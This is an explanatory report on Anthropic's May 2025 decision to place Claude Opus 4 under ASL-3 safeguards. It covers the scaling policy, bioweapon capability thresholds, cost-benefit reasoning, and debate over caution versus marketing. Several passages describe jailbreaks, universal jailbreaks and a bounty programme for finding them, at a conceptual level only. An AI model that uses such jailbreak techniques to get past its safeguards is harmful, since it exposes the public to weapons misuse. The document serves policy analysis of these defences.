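# Anthropic's activation of AI Safety Level 3 protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025

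## What Anthropic decided on 22 May 2025, and under what rules

Anthropic is an American company that develops the Claude family of large language models. On 22 May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It placed Opus 4, the more capable model, under the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard, a set of safeguards it had never applied to a model before. Sonnet 4 stayed under the ASL-2 Standard, the baseline for every earlier Claude model. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 because its tests had not allowed it to rule out that the model could significantly help a novice obtain a biological or similar weapon, though it had not found that the model could do so.

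Anthropic made this decision under its own Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework, first published in September 2023, that ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous model capabilities. METR, a non-profit that works on AI safety, had introduced the general idea that year, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with policies of this kind. No regulator enforces Anthropic's policy. The company judges its own compliance, as Perrigo noted in the TIME article *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, and would face no penalty for a breach except perhaps some damage to its reputation.

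Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was in force on 22 May 2025 and was then eight days old. The rules described below are from that version. Anthropic (2026) has since rewritten the policy as version 3.0, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July 2026.

### A threshold for the model, a standard for the company

In the policy, a Capability Threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which Anthropic considers its existing safeguards inadequate, and an ASL Standard is a package of safeguards. Anthropic applied the ASL-3 Standard to Opus 4 without having found that the model had crossed the threshold. People sometimes call Opus 4 "an ASL-3 model". The first version of the policy did apply the label to models as well as safeguards, but Anthropic dropped that usage in October 2024.

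That threshold is CBRN-3, where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Anthropic defines it as the ability to "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds in obtaining ...". A shorter version in the same policy gives an undergraduate degree as an example of a basic background in STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), and describes helping such people "create/obtain and deploy" the weapons. Read literally, the first wording sets a lower bar, because help with a single step would be enough. Anthropic used both wordings in the documents it published with the release.

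To judge whether a model has crossed the threshold, Anthropic compares what would-be attackers could achieve with full access to it with what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023. It assumes that they have funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. The fixed baseline prevents a new model from seeming harmless merely because earlier models were already helpful. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is hard to make in practice. It also treats its list of the specific capabilities that would worry it as sensitive, so outsiders cannot see exactly where the threshold is.

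A model reaches a higher threshold, CBRN-4, if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Anthropic's working definition of CBRN-4 is a model that would let people with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. Separate thresholds cover the automation of AI research, but they were not the basis for the decision on Opus 4.

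Each ASL Standard has two parts. The Deployment Standard guards against misuse by people who use the model. One common route to misuse is a jailbreak, a prompting technique that gets a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. The most worrying kind is a universal jailbreak, which reliably gets past the safeguards on most questions in a domain. The Security Standard protects the model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, because anyone with a copy can run the model without any safeguards.

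| | ASL-2 Standard | ASL-3 Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Model cards and a usage policy; training to refuse harmful requests; automated detection of misuse; checks on customers' fine-tuning; a reporting channel and a bounty for universal jailbreaks | Robustness to persistent attempts at misuse: an analysis of the threats, several layers of defence, adversarial testing, quick repair of jailbreaks, monitoring, criteria for trusted users, equivalent protection on partners' platforms |
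| Security | Protection against most opportunistic attackers | Strong protection against most attackers, including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but not state programmes that specifically target Anthropic |

Anthropic interpreted the broad wording of the ASL-3 column narrowly. It set out to identify the most likely ways AI could help someone make and use a CBRN weapon, and to put significant obstacles in their way. It expected such a person to need dozens of queries over weeks or months, so the new measures, chiefly filters that check inputs and outputs in real time, are aimed at long chains of assistance. Anthropic explained in its announcement that the measures were not meant to stop the model from giving out a single well-known fact, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent.

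### Where the burden of proof falls

Under version 2.2, Anthropic first checks whether a new model is notably more capable than the last one it examined in full. A model qualifies if there has been a fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure that combines raw computation with better algorithms, or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting have accumulated. It then gets a comprehensive assessment, in which the company has to argue for safety. Anthropic must map the plausible threats, run tests, make a serious effort to draw out what the model can do, and forecast how the scores might change before the next assessment.

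Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the technical report on Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, describes two kinds of test. Most are rule-out evaluations, in which Anthropic sets a performance mark and a model that falls short of it is safely below the threshold. A rule-in evaluation is a harder test, meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold. It usually requires a trial with human participants, which makes it slow and expensive. Opus 4 did too well for Anthropic to rule out that it had crossed the threshold, but nobody had yet shown that it had.

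The human trials measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with other tools, often given as a ratio of scores. Where it can, Anthropic runs its tests on a helpful-only model, a version without the refusal training. It does this because refusals would hide what the model can do, and because the policy requires testers to assume that an attacker might jailbreak the model or steal its weights.

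If Anthropic cannot show that a model is far enough below the threshold, it must "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It must then apply the ASL-3 safeguards and confirm that the model does not need ASL-4. A footnote describes a possibly long period in which a model is not demonstrably close to the threshold but the company still cannot rule out the risk to its own satisfaction, which is more or less what happened with Opus 4.

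This rule is slightly at odds with how Anthropic described its choice. In the announcement, Anthropic presented the step as proactive, and as something the policy allows when the company wants to err on the side of caution. It also acknowledged that the policy requires the higher standard whenever it has not yet determined that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold. These descriptions can both be true if they apply to different moments. Anthropic chose to prepare the safeguards before it had to, but once the tests on Opus 4 had come back inconclusive, its own rules no longer permitted a release under ASL-2. Its only remaining discretion was in judging whether the results showed that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold, a judgement Anthropic makes itself.

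Anthropic's Frontier Red Team runs the tests and writes a capability report, which the Alignment Stress Testing team reviews and criticises. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the decision. The officer is a staff member whose job is to reduce catastrophic risk, mainly by making sure that the company carries out the policy. Before going ahead, the two share their decision with the board of directors and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. Version 2.2 does not require either body's approval for the release.

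If a model needs ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic does not have ready, the policy allows stopgaps that give the same level of assurance, such as blocking certain responses or handing a sensitive topic to a weaker model. If Anthropic cannot provide such stopgaps, it must withdraw the model. Anthropic therefore had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to build the safeguards early, since it could not sell its most capable model without them or an equivalent stopgap.

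### From the February warning to the May release

Anthropic released the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. The early test results were hard to interpret, and the two internal teams exchanged several rounds of reports and critiques before the company settled on ASL-2. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* records better performance in every domain tested and some uplift among participants working on stand-ins for weapons tasks. It also warns of a "substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards".

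After that launch, Anthropic decided to put its next most advanced model under enhanced protections even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company wanted to be able to apply the safeguards before they became mandatory and to start early on the considerable refinement it expected the first version to need. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave Perrigo a more practical motive in May, while the work was still under way: "We really don't want to impact customers."

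Anthropic also changed its rules on 31 March, when it issued version 2.1 of the policy. This version added the CBRN-4 threshold and dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time the company had developed models at the level below. In the original 2023 policy, Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* objected that the policy in force in May 2025 still contained no public definition of ASL-4. The objection holds for the safeguards, which version 2.2 leaves to a future update. It is weaker for the capability that would require them, because Anthropic had defined CBRN-4 in March and noted in the policy's changelog that it was dropping the older commitment.

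Anthropic issued version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 14 May, eight days before the release. The revision, which Anthropic called minor, narrowed the range of insiders that the ASL-3 Security Standard must protect against.

On 22 May Anthropic released both models. In the system card it called the ASL-3 measures for Opus 4 a "precautionary, provisional action". It could not clearly rule out that the model needed them, though it did rule out any need for ASL-4. Kaplan told Perrigo, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". The action was provisional because Anthropic was still testing Opus 4, and it said it might remove or adjust the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 4 had not improved enough in the relevant areas to require ASL-3, and therefore did not require ASL-4 either.

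### Whether any developer had done this before

The release of Opus 4 appears to be the first time an AI developer publicly moved a model to heightened safeguards under its own framework. The best independent support comes from Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an October update on research into advanced AI. They describe Anthropic's step alongside comparable ones by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They do not explicitly say that Anthropic came first, but the dates largely support that conclusion. OpenAI took its step in July 2025, when it chose to treat ChatGPT Agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, also without definitive evidence. Fortune (2025) reported that no earlier OpenAI product had received that classification for biological risk. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), Google DeepMind's first early-warning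 alert for chemical and biological risk came with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and the company added further mitigations in response.

Some earlier episodes partly resemble Anthropic's decision. In January 2025 OpenAI rated its o3-mini model "medium" for CBRN risk, a rating that still permitted release. In April OpenAI judged that o3 and o4-mini did not reach its High threshold in any category. It still gave them a monitor that detects prompts about biological and chemical threats, as CADE reported in *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks*. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated less than two weeks before the Opus 4 release, reports that the model had set off an internal alert for its ability to help with cyberattacks. Google promised more frequent testing and faster work on mitigations, but it found that the model had not reached any of the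 critical levels in its framework.

None of these is equivalent to what Anthropic did in May. The comparison covers only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the twelve developers on METR's list, so the claim is firm for those three but only probable for the industry as a whole.

There are three competing explanations for why Anthropic went first. The most favourable is that it was genuinely cautious and accepted real disadvantages because it could not rule out a catastrophic misuse of its model. Others see the decision as marketing, because a company that says its product may be dangerous enough to need special protection is also advertising how powerful the product is and how responsible the company is. The third explanation is that the decision was easy, because the safeguards were already built and affected few customers, and the policy left Anthropic few other options once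 the test results were unclear.

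## The case that it was genuine caution

The decision can be read as genuine caution even if Opus 4 was not dangerous, because Anthropic could not tell whether it was. Treating a dangerous model as safe would have been a far worse mistake than giving a safe model protections it did not need.

### What Anthropic knew and what it feared

Anthropic reported that Opus 4 clearly outperformed Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some proxy tasks for weapons work. Some outside experts who tested the model also found it qualitatively different from any they had tested before. These findings made it harder to argue that Opus 4 was safely below the CBRN-3 threshold, though they did not show that it had crossed it. Anthropic added that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold. Waiting for a firm answer would have meant either holding Opus 4 back for an unknown time or selling it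 under the old safeguards.

Anthropic's other reason was to get a head start on refining the safeguards. It expected the filters to block some legitimate requests and people to find new jailbreaks. A company that waits until it knows a model is dangerous has to fix these problems when it already needs the safeguards to work. This is probably the strongest part of Anthropic's case, because it holds even if Opus 4 was below the threshold, as long as some later model was likely to cross it.

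In the interview with Perrigo, Jared Kaplan said the specific risk was "uplifting a novice terrorist, someone like Timothy McVeigh", who killed 168 people with a truck bomb in Oklahoma City in 1995. Anthropic's modelling suggested that such a person might be able to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous version of the flu. Kaplan contrasted the 10 or 100 people a terrorist might kill by most other means with the millions who had died of COVID.

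Kaplan also admitted that Anthropic had not established that the model was risky. He said it was "close enough that we can't rule it out", and that in such cases the company wanted to "bias towards caution". He added that Anthropic was not trying to block help with every biological weapon, since some could kill people without causing a pandemic. This limits the precautions but is consistent with caution, because it concentrates the effort where the harm would be greatest.

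Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more definite in January 2026, when he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that measurements from mid-2025 showed models "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas, and that this led to the decision on Opus 4. His account is compatible with the documents from May, since doubling a very small chance still leaves a small chance, and a model can help in some areas without helping with the whole task. But the May documents better show what Anthropic was prepared to assert when it made the decision.

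### Not knowing as a reason to act

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, gave the most forceful defence of the decision by an outsider. In *Claude 4 You*, he treated the release as a test of character, in which a company facing a possible danger can either look for a technical reason why its precautions do not yet apply or follow the spirit of its policy. He argued that any sane risk manager will "treat not knowing if you are at risk as meaning you are at risk". He complained that many people instead treat unproven dangers from AI as if they did not exist.

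Anthropic acted against an incentive in its own policy when it activated the protections in May 2025, which is some evidence of good faith. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that under the old policy, reaching a higher threshold would trigger costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic a perverse incentive not to declare that it had reached one. The evidence is modest, however, because Anthropic never declared that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold and already had the safeguards ready. Critics also reply that its policy left it no choice.

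Mowshowitz also argued that too much security is easier to correct than too little, because a company can always lower its requirements later but cannot always raise them. He did not explain why, but a thief who has copied the model weights keeps them whatever the company does next, and nobody can recall advice that a model has already given. He thought Anthropic would probably find eventually that Opus 4 did not need ASL-3, and said that a return to ASL-2 would be "the system working as designed". In his view, if an organisation never has to scale back excessive security, it is not applying enough.

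He praised the decision to activate the safeguards but doubted that they would stop a determined attacker. He also thought it "dangerously bad form" for Anthropic to narrow its insider-threat requirement just before the release, because it looked as though the company could not meet the original requirement in time.

The point about stepping back is a sound warning against hindsight, since a precaution is not foolish just because the danger turns out to be absent. But stepping back may be harder than Mowshowitz assumed. Looking back in February 2026, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risks were low, but those results did not show that the risks were high either. A rule that requires evidence of safety is therefore easy to trigger and hard to undo as models improve. A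 return to ASL-2 would have been good evidence that the system worked, but if Anthropic keeps the protections, that alone does not show that Opus 4 needed them.

### The reasoning as a calculation

Neither Anthropic nor Mowshowitz wrote down a formula, but their reasoning fits a standard rule for decisions under uncertainty. A company should add the protections when

p × H × s > C

Here p is the probability that the model has the dangerous capability. H is the expected yearly harm if it does and has no extra protection, after allowing for the small chance that anyone tries an attack and succeeds. s is the share of that harm the safeguards would prevent, and C is their yearly cost to the company and its users. The safeguards break even when p equals C / (H × s). If the possible harm is very large compared with the cost, even a small chance that the model is dangerous justifies them.

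For H there is at least an initial published estimate, though it appeared after the decision. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considered a future in which AI systems let an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in STEM synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also help them plan an attack. He estimated that, without further safeguards, the annual chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That increase amounts to about 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, or roughly $100 billion in damage.

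The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates of the real risk from Opus 4. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model has the dangerous capability, and that H is $10 billion a year, only a tenth of Righetti's figure, because attackers could also turn to other models. If the safeguards prevent half of the harm and cost $100 million a year, the expected harm prevented is 0.10 × $10 billion × 0.5, or $500 million a year, five times the cost. The safeguards break even at a 2% chance that the model has the capability, so they would be worth having even if Anthropic were 95% sure that the model was harmless.

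The result depends heavily on H, as this table shows. It keeps the other three inputs the same.

| Yearly harm if the model is dangerous (H) | Expected harm prevented | Break-even probability | Worth $100 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $50 million | 20% | No |
| $10 billion | $500 million | 2% | Yes |
| $100 billion | $5 billion | 0.2% | Yes |

H is also the input that people know least about. The largest figure in the table is 100 times the smallest, but Righetti's 90% range for yearly deaths in the AI scenario is 1,200 to 305,000, a factor of about 250. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) reviewed his model. Their median estimates rose from 2,000 deaths a year to 8,000, about half the increase he found.

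A larger survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median answer was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several hypothetical capabilities. The two exercises produced fairly similar relative increases, but both rely on judgement, and there is no record of such attacks to check them against.

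Test results for a model also don't translate directly into harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected that if a future laboratory trial showed a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double.

The probability p and the share s are no easier to estimate. Anthropic published no probability that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives one relevant forecast about the safeguards, that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on one day in every five to ten, or less often. This guess about how often the defences fail does not convert neatly into s, the share of harm prevented, because an attacker who needs weeks of help might give up when a jailbreak stops working or might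 wait for the next one. Anthropic could hope to measure only the cost, C.

Anthropic acknowledged in the same report that nobody could quantify the risk from solid real-world statistics or make confident numerical statements about the expected damage. It therefore settled for putting obstacles in the most likely paths to harm instead of setting a numerical target. Anthropic's September 2025 post *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* places biorisk from LLMs among low-probability, high-impact risks. A footnote adds that the company's staff debate how large the risk is, and even whether they can meaningfully estimate it.

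Uncertainty about the size of the harm strengthens the argument for protection, because the worst case raises the average far above the middle value. If the three values of H in the table were equally likely, the average would be $37 billion and the expected harm prevented would be $1.85 billion. A sceptic can fairly object that this average depends mostly on the worst case, which has the least evidence behind it.

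### Where the argument proves too much

The rule is not specific to Opus 4. With a break-even probability of 2%, Anthropic would have to protect every model that it could not clear with 98% confidence, which could easily include weaker ones. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as 'Ethical' AI Alternative* (2025), senior safety staff told Amodei in February 2025 that, without the right safeguards, people could use Claude 3.7 Sonnet to help create bioweapons. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that after almost a week of work, the team decided the model was less powerful than they had feared.

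Anthropic released it under ASL-2 despite having measured some uplift among novices. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* reported that even the best plan written with the model's help contained critical mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world. Those mistakes are a good reason to think the danger was less likely, but it is hard to see how a week of work could have brought the probability below 2%. Sonnet 4, which Anthropic also left at ASL-2, raises the same difficulty. By then the safeguards existed, and extending them to a second model would presumably have cost less than building them.

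A defender can reasonably reply that the policy has a threshold so that the company does not have to protect every model whose risk is above zero. But this means that Anthropic's judgement of what was "sufficiently far below" the threshold determined which models got the safeguards, rather than the principle that ignorance counts as risk.

The principle could also justify much more than ASL-3. In the worked example, safeguards that prevent half of the harm still leave $500 million of expected harm each year, and a company that took Mowshowitz's maxim literally might not release the model until it knew more. Anthropic did not go that far, and wrote in the safeguards report that its policy did not require extraordinarily restrictive measures whose costs were disproportionate to their benefits.

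A different problem is that the argument for caution, if it is right, applied to other companies' models as well. SecureBio, one of the organisations that Anthropic consulted on biological threats, had helped develop a virology troubleshooting test. TIME reported that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% on it, and Seth Donoughe of SecureBio said he was a "little nervous" that virtually anyone now had access to an AI virology expert. OpenAI warned in 2025, in a passage that Righetti quotes, that models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Supporters of the argument can accept that it applied to these companies too, and OpenAI took a similar step in July.

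However, comparable models also weaken the case for protecting Opus 4 alone. Mowshowitz said that users who found the filters annoying could switch to Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3 or Gemini, and a would-be attacker could do the same. If switching cut the share of harm prevented from 50% to 5%, the benefit in the example would fall to $50 million, half the cost. The actual reduction depends on how useful those other models were for a weapons project, which a virology test score cannot establish.

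Kaplan answered that Anthropic could influence the rest of the industry. He told Perrigo that safety practices elsewhere might improve if Anthropic showed that it could constrain itself without an economic loss. This partly happened. In its February 2026 review, Anthropic wrote that some other companies had adopted similar filters for bioweapons, and that it had been able to apply ASL-3 at a reasonable cost. But it conceded that its uncertainty about the danger made "a weak external case" for action across the industry. Amodei had warned a month earlier that nothing required companies to keep such filters, and that competitors could save money by removing them.

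## The case that it was marketing or an easy call

A sceptic can agree that the calculation favoured protecting Opus 4 and still doubt that this is why Anthropic did it. The company may have wanted the publicity. Or the decision may have required so little sacrifice, and been so close to mandatory under the policy, that it is poor evidence of how Anthropic would behave when caution requires a large one.

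### A warning that works as an advertisement

Announcing special protections for a language model helps to sell it. The public hears that the model might help a novice build a weapon, which implies that it is very capable, and that the company has taken precautions, which implies that the company is responsible.

The warning was also almost impossible to refute, because Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the danger. It ran most of the tests itself, kept its list of worrying capabilities secret and judged its own compliance with the policy. Anthropic could take credit for caution if further testing cleared the model, or point to the warning if something went wrong.

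Anthropic took the news to the press rather than relying on a technical report alone. Jared Kaplan talked to Perrigo before the release, and TIME ran the story as an exclusive on launch day. According to Obsolete, the article appeared early, disappeared, and returned at about 9:45 a.m. Pacific time, just as the models became available. That looks like an agreed publication time, which is normal for a product launch.

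Some coverage left out Anthropic's hedging. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN 56 Google Releases Veo 3* (2025), a newsletter from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, described ASL-3 as a designation for models that pose substantial risk. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code*, an article on a technology news site, reported that Anthropic had classified both new models as Level 3. Anthropic had announced a set of safeguards for only one model, Claude Opus 4, and had not established that it was dangerous. Even so, a customer who remembered only that the new Claude was alarmingly capable would have come away with a flattering impression of it.

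Few critics called the activation itself marketing. The clearest published example is an aside in The Stack, which said a cynic might wonder about the "potential marketing utility of such warnings" when Anthropic had more than 1,700 models to compete with. The Stack judged that the risks remained low, citing Anthropic's own finding that both models made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers from succeeding. But it also reported that testers had seen substantially more risk from Opus 4 in parts of the process of acquiring a bioweapon. In an online discussion that began the day after the release, one commenter argued much more bluntly that policies like Anthropic's are toothless and serve only to make a company look responsible and to hype its models.

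Better-known critics have made similar charges, but about Anthropic in general or about other decisions. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, has long objected that Anthropic concentrates on future catastrophes rather than the harm that chatbots already do. When Anthropic later changed its safety policy, she said in AI Now's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. In AI Now's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear weapon*, she dismissed a separate filter for nuclear topics as security theatre. When Anthropic withheld a later model from the public, she said in AI Now's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin* that this served its "safety first" image and made its claims harder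 for outsiders to check. Another expert quoted in that article disagreed and thought the claims substantial.

David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, is the only government official among these critics. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic warns its new AI too dangerous* reported that Sacks accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", and presented this as a charge that the company used safety warnings as a marketing strategy. He was talking about Claude Mythos, which Anthropic restricted to about 40 companies in April 2026 because of its hacking ability.

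Only part of this applies to Opus 4. Khlaaf's argument about the nuclear filter is that a model that never had access to nuclear secrets cannot reveal them. That is much less reassuring in biology, where much of the relevant knowledge is in published research. Her complaint about outside checking does apply, because in May 2025 the public had to rely on Anthropic's account of where the threshold lay and how close Opus 4 was to it.

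### Reputation as part of the design

Although Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, was one of the sharpest critics of the release, he told the blunt commenter that Anthropic's employees do not regard the policy as public relations, and that his best guess was that Dario Amodei does not either. But he mostly agreed that the policy was toothless, and thought that its more subjective criteria would depend on whatever Amodei and Kaplan considered reasonable.

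The commenter replied that a policy can work as public relations without anyone consciously intending it to. This is a fair point, and it limits what Greenblatt's answer can establish. He described what people at Anthropic believe, but didn't deny that the policy makes the company look good or that looking good might influence how its leaders read a doubtful test result.

Anthropic had also committed to saying publicly that Opus 4 had new safeguards, and why. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) requires it to publish summaries of its capability and safeguards reports when it deploys a model, and to notify a US government body if a model needs more than ASL-2. The policy did not require an exclusive interview.

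Such policies were meant to work through publicity. Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) recalls the original hope that a company which had publicly linked certain safeguards to safe development would be embarrassed to fall short and would work hard to avoid it. According to Perrigo, Anthropic also claims that its policy has started a "race to the top" in which AI companies compete to build the best safety systems. Neither mechanism can work unless people notice. No regulator enforces a voluntary policy, so a company has little except its reputation to make it comply. Anthropic's interest in its reputation therefore does not show that the precautions were a pretence.

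The behaviour of Anthropic's competitors is some evidence against the marketing explanation. If warnings of danger help sell models, OpenAI and Google could have issued them that spring too, but both reported that their newest models fell short of the critical levels in their frameworks. A company already known for safety may, however, gain more from such a warning than its rivals would.

Some of the publicity was also negative. The Center for AI Safety said the release showed the danger of relying on voluntary governance, because Anthropic had loosened several commitments beforehand. Anthropic had changed its security requirement eight days before the launch, so it probably expected some criticism.

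A desire for good publicity is a good explanation for how Anthropic announced the decision. It is a weaker explanation for the safeguards themselves, unless they were for show or cost almost nothing.

### Safeguards prepared in advance

The easy-call argument does not require any insincerity. Anthropic may have meant every word about caution and still have given up very little.

Anthropic had been preparing its ASL-3 safeguards for at least seven months before it released Opus 4. In October 2024 it published a non-binding outline that already contained the main parts of the later system: controls on who gets access, classifiers that check prompts and answers in real time, slower monitoring after the fact, and a procedure for fixing newly discovered jailbreaks. The outline also listed planned security controls, many of which Anthropic said were already in place. Before the launch, Anthropic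 tested the new filters on the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet through a programme with the security company HackerOne, which paid outside researchers to find universal jailbreaks.

The new measures were narrow as well. At first the real-time filters covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also refers to chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic expected the filters to affect a small range of traffic and add only moderate computing costs. No evidence has emerged that Anthropic delayed a release to finish them. Customers could also avoid the filters by using Sonnet 4, which cost a fifth as much as Opus 4, according to the prices Mowshowitz listed.

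The timing of Anthropic's conclusions also gives some support to the sceptical view. In February, before the production safeguards were ready, Anthropic resolved some hard-to-interpret results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in favour of ASL-2. In May, when the safeguards were ready, it found that it could not rule out the danger from Opus 4. Perhaps Anthropic raised its standard of proof because it could now apply the safeguards. But Opus 4 also did better on the tests than the earlier model, so the sequence is equally consistent with an honest reading of the evidence.

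Karnofsky's account is the best reply, because it describes how much work lay behind the decision. Engineers had to build the filters into Anthropic's production systems and keep them running cheaply as both kept changing. Other staff handled complaints from customers whose legitimate requests the filters had blocked, and decided who should get exemptions. Companies that offer Claude on their own platforms had to run the same filters. Much of this depended on people in different departments who had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as hard to jailbreak without something very much like the policy. He thinks some people would probably have made it a priority, others would not, and the protection would have been weak.

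He has an interest in this account because he was advising the company on the policy at the time. Yet he also admits to being "pretty uncertain" whether the goal was worth all the energy and priority it received, and he worries that the attention to protecting model weights drew effort away from more ordinary security work. Those burdens were real, even if customers were not charged for them. But Anthropic had done most of the difficult work before May 2025 and could not recover that effort by choosing ASL-2 at launch, so the decision may have been easy by then.

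### Whether Anthropic had a choice

Anthropic's talk of precaution seems to conflict with its binding rule partly because "required" is used in two senses. When Anthropic wrote that it had not determined whether the ASL-3 Standard "is required for this model", it meant that Opus 4 might not be dangerous enough to need the protection. The policy fairly plainly obliged Anthropic to apply the protection anyway, since its glossary defines the ASL-3 Standard as safeguards "required when a model cannot be certified as ASL-2 appropriate". The only softer wording is in a footnote, where Anthropic writes that it will "choose to implement" the safeguards during periods of unresolved doubt.

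Under a plan it made after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic would have applied ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 even if tests had cleared the model. Its policy required the same protections if the tests showed that the model had crossed the threshold or left the question open. Every result short of a finding that called for ASL-4 would have led to the same safeguards, so the activation alone reveals very little about what Anthropic had found.

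Anthropic's rule applies to storing a model as well as releasing one, so keeping Opus 4 off the market would not have freed the company from it. Without ASL-3 security or an equivalent stopgap, Anthropic would have had to delete the weights, and it could not have trained any model of similar or greater ability until the security was in place. For a business that depends on training better models, this was a much larger threat than losing one product.

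Anthropic had some ways to avoid the requirement. Its leaders could have read the results more generously. The company could have changed the rule, with its board's approval and after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under another footnote, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival without equivalent protection was passing a threshold, or about to, and was thereby creating a serious risk for the world. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and make a serious case to the US government for regulation. Apart from the late change on insiders, it used none of these options for Opus 4.

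The journalist Garrison Lovely, who writes Obsolete, asked what a commitment is worth if Anthropic can withdraw it without public scrutiny, as he thought it had done with its 2023 promise to define ASL-4. A company spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed how the levels work. Anthropic added that it had defined the capabilities that would require ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests for detecting the approach of those capabilities, and that the current policy does not contain them. He also corrected his article to acknowledge that Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy on its website. The spokesperson denied that the company could alter its commitments at any time, citing the need for board approval. One of Obsolete's readers asked whether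 Anthropic had technically broken the promise, since it had not found that Opus 4 was over the threshold.

This history fits what Greenblatt expected. He thought that if Anthropic could not meet a standard, its leaders would do what they considered best by manoeuvring within the policy, editing it in some defensible way, or openly loosening it and blaming other companies' weaker precautions. He did not expect Anthropic to clearly and deliberately breach its procedures.

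A sceptic cannot easily argue both that the policy does not constrain Anthropic and that it left the company no choice in May 2025. In the first case, Anthropic's leaders followed the policy because they wanted to, and they deserve some credit for that. In the second, the policy was more than public relations. A sceptic can reply that the policy binds Anthropic only when compliance requires little sacrifice, but then the argument depends on how much Anthropic sacrificed.

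### The comparison with o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 23 May, the day after the release, Greenblatt wrote that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were, as far as he could tell, about as likely as Opus 4 to cross the ASL-3 threshold, and that their safeguards were much worse. He gave no figures. The Center for AI Safety noted that several leading models had outperformed human experts on tests of virology knowledge that has both peaceful and harmful uses. Those results make his estimate plausible, but a virology test does not measure whether a novice could produce a weapon. OpenAI did protect o3 with a monitor for biological and chemical threats.

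If Greenblatt was roughly right, three companies had similar models and only one concluded that it could not rule out the danger. OpenAI and Google took the easier option of finding that their models fell short of the threshold and releasing them without the full set of protections. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* (2025), a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, says that its author objected to such findings at the time, arguing that the companies' test reports did not support their claims that the models lacked dangerous biological capabilities. On this evidence, not every developer would have activated the safeguards in Anthropic's place.

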